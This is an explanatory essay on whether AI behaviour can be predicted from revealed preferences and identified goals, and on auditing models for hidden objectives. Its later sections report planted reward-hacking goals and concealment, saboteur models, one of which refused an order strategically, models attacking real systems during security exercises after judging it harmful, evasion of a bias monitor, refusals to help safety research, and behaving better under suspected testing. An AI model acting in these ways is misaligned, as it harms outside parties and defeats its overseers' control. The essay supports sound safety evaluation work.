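*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing whether a model's choices are consistent, using revealed-preference theorems like Afriat's. The tester doesn't need to know any right answers and can generate as many problems as necessary. A model's probabilities can be tested in a similar way. A model that gives rain a 60 per cent chance and no rain a 60 per cent chance should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't. It would then lose 20 cents whatever the weather.

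If a model's answers meet all of these conditions, no further test of the same answers can show that the model is irrational. Sen thought that consistency could never be judged from choices alone. Testers face this problem in practice, because they have to decide which answers to treat as coming from the same chooser. Andrews suggests keeping the model in one role for each batch of questions, since there is no reason to expect a forecaster and a shopper to answer alike.

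Andrews adds that a perfectly consistent model might have terrible aims, and that many utility functions can fit the same data. Consistency can therefore leave many choices open. Suppose an assistant has $10 to spend on drinks for the office. Coffee and tea cost $1 each, and it buys five of each. The next day coffee costs $2 and it has $15. If it again spends everything, it can buy anything from no coffees and fifteen teas to seven coffees and one tea. Consistency rules out six or seven coffees, because those combinations would have cost only $9 and $8 the day before, when it chose five of each, which it can still afford. The other six combinations remain possible.

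Real assistants can also misread what they are choosing from. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an assistant that first interprets a menu of options, perhaps wrongly, and then picks the option it ranks highest in that interpretation. The model requires only that if one menu contains another, the interpretation of the first also contains the interpretation of the second. Kops and Tsakas prove that if the assistant's recommendations avoid a certain kind of cycle, some ranking and some pattern of misreading can explain them all, though the ranking need not be unique.

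Suppose the assistant reads "water" as "tea" and prefers coffee to tea. It recommends coffee whenever the menu has it and tea otherwise, even when the menu offers only water. These recommendations are consistent in the required sense, but they don't show where the assistant ranks water, which could be above coffee, below tea or in between. If engineers correct the misreading, the assistant might start recommending water from every menu that includes it, or only when there is nothing else. A user who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water would have had no reason beforehand to suspect that the assistant's preferences differed from their own.

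Kops and Tsakas also show when an observer can recover both the ranking and the misreadings. For this to be possible, the assistant must never treat one menu as part of another unless it really is. One-item menus expose the fault in this example, since the assistant answers "tea" to a menu of tea and to a menu of water. This check is easy with three drinks, but the full analysis uses choices from every possible menu, and ten drinks make 1,023 menus.

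### From choosing to doing

Utilities fitted to a model's choices can predict its other choices of the same kind very well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that utilities fitted to seven recent models predicted 94 per cent of held-out pairwise choices. The researchers then tested whether the same utilities predicted anything else, as they describe in a LessWrong post, *do llms have desires*. They asked the models to write persuasive essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that a good result would bring about an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking.

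No model reliably wrote better on any of the tasks when good work would lead to an outcome it preferred. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives made no difference. Three other language models judged the quality, and they could detect improvement, since they rated the work higher on all four tasks when the models were told to try harder. The models also responded to the stakes, tending to write worse when a good result would supposedly fund something harmful, such as a bioweapon.

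The researchers infer that these preferences don't motivate models the way desires motivate people. A commenter wondered whether training had already pushed the models to do their best every time, but they did better when told to try harder. The result could also be read differently, since a conscientious translator may have strong views about which clients to accept and still take equal care over every client's work. The experiment shows that an evaluator can't use fitted utilities to forecast effort, but they might still forecast which job a model will take.

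In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) studied choices of that sort by making 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models, a pattern Ajayi and colleagues didn't find for choices between written outcomes.

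Results from other settings are mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the preferences models showed on standard tests did not consistently account for how they played strategic games. But *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that an observer could predict a capable model's decisions fairly well from a single belief inferred from its other answers. The observer needed to know less about each new setting when the model was more capable.

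### Costs fitted to medical decisions

In the most demanding test, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft tried to forecast how a model's decisions would change under new instructions (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*). They gave models patient descriptions from four areas of medicine, including heart disease and diabetes. For each patient, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, the model estimated how likely the patient was to have the condition.

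The researchers could use the model's beliefs and decisions to estimate three penalties, for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral. Suppose these are 1, 4 and 0.5, and the model thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of illness. Diagnosing the illness has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, ruling it out has one of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and deferring has a penalty of 0.5, so the model should defer. If the penalty for a missed illness were only 1, ruling it out would have an expected penalty of 0.3 and would be the best choice. The researchers assumed that models follow the Boltzmann rule and looked for the penalties that made the actual decisions most likely. Only the ratios between the penalties are meaningful, since doubling all of them has the same effect as a change in β.

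They then checked how often each model's decision was the best one given its belief and a set of costs:

| Model | Costs the model said it would use | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, when the prompt also gave the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
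| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The models described their own priorities badly, often exaggerating how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. An evaluator who asked GPT-5 how heavily it weighed each outcome, when the model had little time to reason, would have mispredicted three in four of its decisions. Weights fitted to the models' decisions did much better, though they had the advantage of being tested on those same decisions. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, so predicting that they would always defer would have worked as well as any set of weights.

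Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but they often fell short of the target or overshot it, and in a minority of cases they moved the wrong way. When the prompt specified costs, the improvement in decisions predicted from the original estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers used costs estimated after the prompt, but those estimates came too late to forecast its effect.

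Predictions failed altogether for prompts that gave the model the true probability of illness. If a model's goal and beliefs were separate, better information would change its beliefs but not the penalties that make up its goal. Predictions based on that assumption had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements, so the cases that should have improved most tended to improve slightly less than others. Given an explicit probability, the models deferred less, as though the penalty for deferring had risen. Although the researchers had changed only the information, the penalties they had measured no longer described the models.

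## What can a safety evaluator conclude from an identified goal?

Evaluators who try to identify an unfamiliar model's goal usually can't check their answer, because nobody knows for certain what the goal is. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic avoided this problem by planting a goal in a model and asking other people to find it.

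### Finding a planted goal

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Marks and colleagues invented flaws in reward models, taught one of Anthropic's models about them, and trained it to exploit some of them. They hoped to give the model the goal of producing whatever answers reward models score highly. They also trained it never to admit this. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which uses a later version built on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, points out that an outsider can't spot the flaws from the model's answers because the flaws are fictional.

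Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal or how it had acquired it. Three teams found the goal. They searched the training data, prompted the model in ways that bypassed its training to conceal the goal, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not find the goal.

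Knowing the model's goal allowed predictions that a list of its observed habits would not. The model also exploited flaws that it had learned about but had not been trained to exploit. An evaluator who knew the goal and had the full list of flaws could have foreseen this. The evaluator would have needed the list because the model was acting on false beliefs about reward models. Someone who knew the goal but looked up what real reward models score highly could easily have predicted the wrong habits.

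*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to an AI agent. In one run, the agent examined the model's internals, guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by testing it. The agent found the hidden goal in only 13 per cent of attempts, partly because it stuck to its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. The researchers had used this puzzle while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on other puzzles.

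A failed search for a hidden behaviour is hard to interpret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models. An investigating agent that could only chat with a model named the behaviour among its ten guesses in 35.5 per cent of runs. With the best tool, which had another model write varied texts for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58 per cent. That tool worked more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but it helped little on models that had learned from example conversations and been trained harder not to confess. Someone auditing a real model doesn't know how it learned its behaviour, so they can't tell how reassuring it is to find nothing.

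Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide that aim. They mixed these with two harmless versions. A human auditor who read transcripts from an automated auditing agent sorted all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because thousands of other transcripts obscured the clear cases.

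Even a correct description of the saboteurs' aim would have predicted only some of what they did. They also damaged some coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which an aim of sabotaging Anthropic doesn't predict. And one of them refused an unauthorised order to release another AI model outside the company, reasoning that the order might be a test and that refusing could earn it more freedom for sabotage later. An evaluator who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the saboteur's favour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as systems grow more capable, since a system with bad aims may behave well to further them.

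### From a goal to an action

An evaluator who has established that a system has goal G needs at least six more premises to conclude that it will do X.

| Premise | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| G applies in the new case as the evaluator expects | Tests where rival descriptions of the goal predict different actions, such as moving the coin in CoinRun |
| Nothing else the system values outweighs G | Tests that set G against rules, honesty or other people's interests |
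| The system's decision rule leads from G to X | Runs where the best option, the first acceptable one and the permitted one all differ |
| The system believes that X serves G | Its answers and reasoning, together with changes in its conduct when the evidence in front of it changes |
| X will be available, and the alternatives will be worse | Records of real deployments, including tools, permissions and how often the approved method fails |
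| G will persist until then | Long runs, and repeat tests after further training or a change of prompt |

The training history is a natural place to look for evidence on the first premise. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent may misgeneralise, as the one in CoinRun did, whenever two very different goals fit its training environment equally well. The 2025 bounds on prediction don't cover this risk because they assume the goal is known. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the practical question of how far the training history and behaviour in familiar settings of an agent, or of similar agents, can predict what that agent will pursue in new settings.

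It is hard to change one of an agent's values without changing others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened 24 tendencies one at a time in three open models and measured how the rest changed. For example, fine-tuning the models to be more cooperative also made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts of such side effects had a correlation of about 0.35 with the results. The effects of the same training on the other models were a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.71. Some changes appeared whichever tendency the researchers targeted, which counts against the premise that a goal persists through further training. An evaluator who identified a goal before an update would have to check it again afterwards.

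The name of a value is a poor basis for predicting how a model will behave. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examined 66 values that developers try to instil in models. It found that a model's internal activity while applying these values predicted side effects better than the values' written descriptions did.

The belief premise has better support in some settings. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports forecasts of capable models' decisions that scored between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

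Four security incidents at Anthropic show how much a prediction of an AI system's behavior can depend on premises other than its goal. In each, a Claude model was assigned to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine, and the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left internet access open, and the models broke into real systems. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic reported no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task.

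The models still behaved differently. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly stating that its environment was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers replayed the episode with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that the internet was real, but it carried on in most replays.

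An auditor who checked these models for hidden goals and found none would have been right, but still badly surprised by what the models did. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The auditors didn't know enough about the situations the models would meet. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

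### One goal, two rates

The premise about available options can change a forecast even if all the others hold. Take an agent whose goal is to finish its assigned task. Suppose it takes a forbidden shortcut in 2 per cent of runs when the honest route is open and 18 per cent when it is blocked. (These figures are illustrative, though close to the averages in *Instrumental Choices*.) If the honest route is blocked in a share b of deployments, the overall rate is

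2% × (1 − b) + 18% × b

If 5 per cent of deployments are blocked, the shortcut rate is 1.9 + 0.9 = 2.8 per cent, or 28,000 shortcuts in a million runs. If half are blocked, the rate is 1 + 9 = 10 per cent, or 100,000 shortcuts. The agent has the same goal and tendencies in both cases.

The goal helps here because it gives the evaluator a reason to separate the runs this way. An agent that wants to finish its task has more use for a shortcut when nothing else works, so a sensible evaluator would test that case on purpose. But the evaluator has to get the 2 and the 18 from experiments, and b from whoever runs the deployments. A single average from a test with few blocked tasks would mislead a customer whose permissions are always out of date.

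### Why "deceptive" is a weak label

Some terms for behaviour imply something about goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. To apply this label, an evaluator needs to know what the system believes and wants.

Smith and co-authors point out that we can often guess an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. With animals, we can be fairly confident about the desires, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, so we can work out beliefs from actions. We have no such list for language models. Their beliefs are also unusually easy to change, because a model may take a new prompt as information about the world or as an invitation to play a part. And if a model that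 only chats contradicts itself, no separate action shows which statement it believes.

An act that misleads people may therefore be a plan or a habit. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play, may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

Smith and co-authors discuss a language model with the same ambiguity. Its training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. If the monitor began to penalise critical language too, the model would probably look for another method if it had been planning to get past the monitor, but might go on as before if its behaviour was a reflex. The word "deceptive" fits its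 present behaviour either way, so it doesn't help an evaluator predict which will happen.

Labels can also be wrong in simpler ways. In one test, a user told the model Gemma 3 27B that a correct answer would help in building a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter in reply. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to block the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to add that explanation, but a scorer who looked only at the letter would label the answer deceptive. Anyone who tests a deception detector on such examples may be testing whether it recognises something other than deception.

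A model's written reasoning can help an evaluator. Smith and co-authors accept that when a current model states an intention to deceive, it is usually safe to label its behavior deceptive, but this method misses any deception that the model doesn't put into words. Written reasoning can also mislead evaluators about what a model believes. In July 2026, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the targets were simulated. Two months later it withdrew this explanation, saying that it shouldn't have based such strong claims on what the models said they believed.

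### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that July. During a security exercise, Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer who had no connection with the exercise. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. The model and its assignment were the same in the other 34 runs, so knowing both would not have been enough for an evaluator to predict which runs would include such actions.

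In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation. To the model's summary of its earlier work, they added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real outsider. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the attack. With about four additions, it said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued attacking in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

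The model's stated judgement therefore predicted its conduct very poorly, while an explicit prohibition had a large effect. Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked after saying that real people would be harmed. This gap between judgement and conduct depended partly on how the question was worded, and was clear in only three models when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

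Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete its assigned task, though they call this difficult to analyse. They also found that its reasoning tended towards conclusions that let it continue. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a staged persona, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments they found were for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

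This complicates predicting behaviour from a goal and a set of beliefs, because that method treats the two as separate. If a model's goal of finishing a task affects what it concludes about its surroundings, an evaluator can't establish its beliefs in an interview outside the task and assume they will hold during it. Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest a more general explanation, that training may have taught the model to answer direct questions well without having the same effect on long, difficult assignments.

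### Counting what a system does

An evaluator can also measure propensities directly, without considering goals, by putting a system in many situations and counting how often it behaves in a given way. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, repeating each exercise two to five times per model. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. All eight models had the same kind of assignment, so nobody could have derived these figures from the goal.

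Counting can also reveal behavior that an evaluator with a particular goal in mind wouldn't look for. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage but frequent refusals to help with the research.

Observing no attacks in Opus 5.5's 300 runs does not rule out a low attack rate. A model that attacked 1 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making no attacks in 300 independent runs. These runs repeated the same 100 scenarios three times, so they provide somewhat weaker evidence than 300 independent runs would.

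Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude models, which attacked far less, did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models have improved or have become better at recognising tests. More realistic tests should help. In work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, giving an auditing agent real system prompts, tools and code raised the realism score of its scenarios from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The cheating rate didn't change significantly, which is mildly encouraging for results from less realistic audits of cheating.

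Evidence about motives is most useful when models have the same attack counts. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but the reasons for stopping differed in their written reasoning. Opus 5.5's were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise, while GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that GPT-5.5 might attack more often where attacking is easier. The two zeros alone would give a forecaster no reason to expect that difference. However, the inference relies on the models' own accounts of their reasons, so it needs to be tested with the obstacles removed.

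An evaluator can't safely or convincingly stage some situations, such as one in which a system really could escape all oversight. A rate measured in tests applies to such a situation only if it resembles the tests in the features that affect the system's behaviour, and the rate alone doesn't show which features those are. A hypothesis about the system's goal can suggest which features matter and whether the rate will rise or fall. The evaluator can then test the premises of that forecast separately in safer settings, for instance by checking whether the system still follows a rule when breaking it becomes easier or more rewarding. These tests wouldn't give a rate for the untested situation, but they could show which forecasts deserve more weight.

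An evaluator may not need to predict a system's specific actions to decide whether it should be deployed. In the sabotage test, the human auditor put the chance that each saboteur was working against Anthropic above 97 per cent and would have tried hard to block its broad deployment. The auditor didn't need to know which files the saboteur would delete. A harmless goal is weaker grounds for approving deployment, because the models that broke into real systems were, as far as Anthropic could tell, only trying to finish an exercise.
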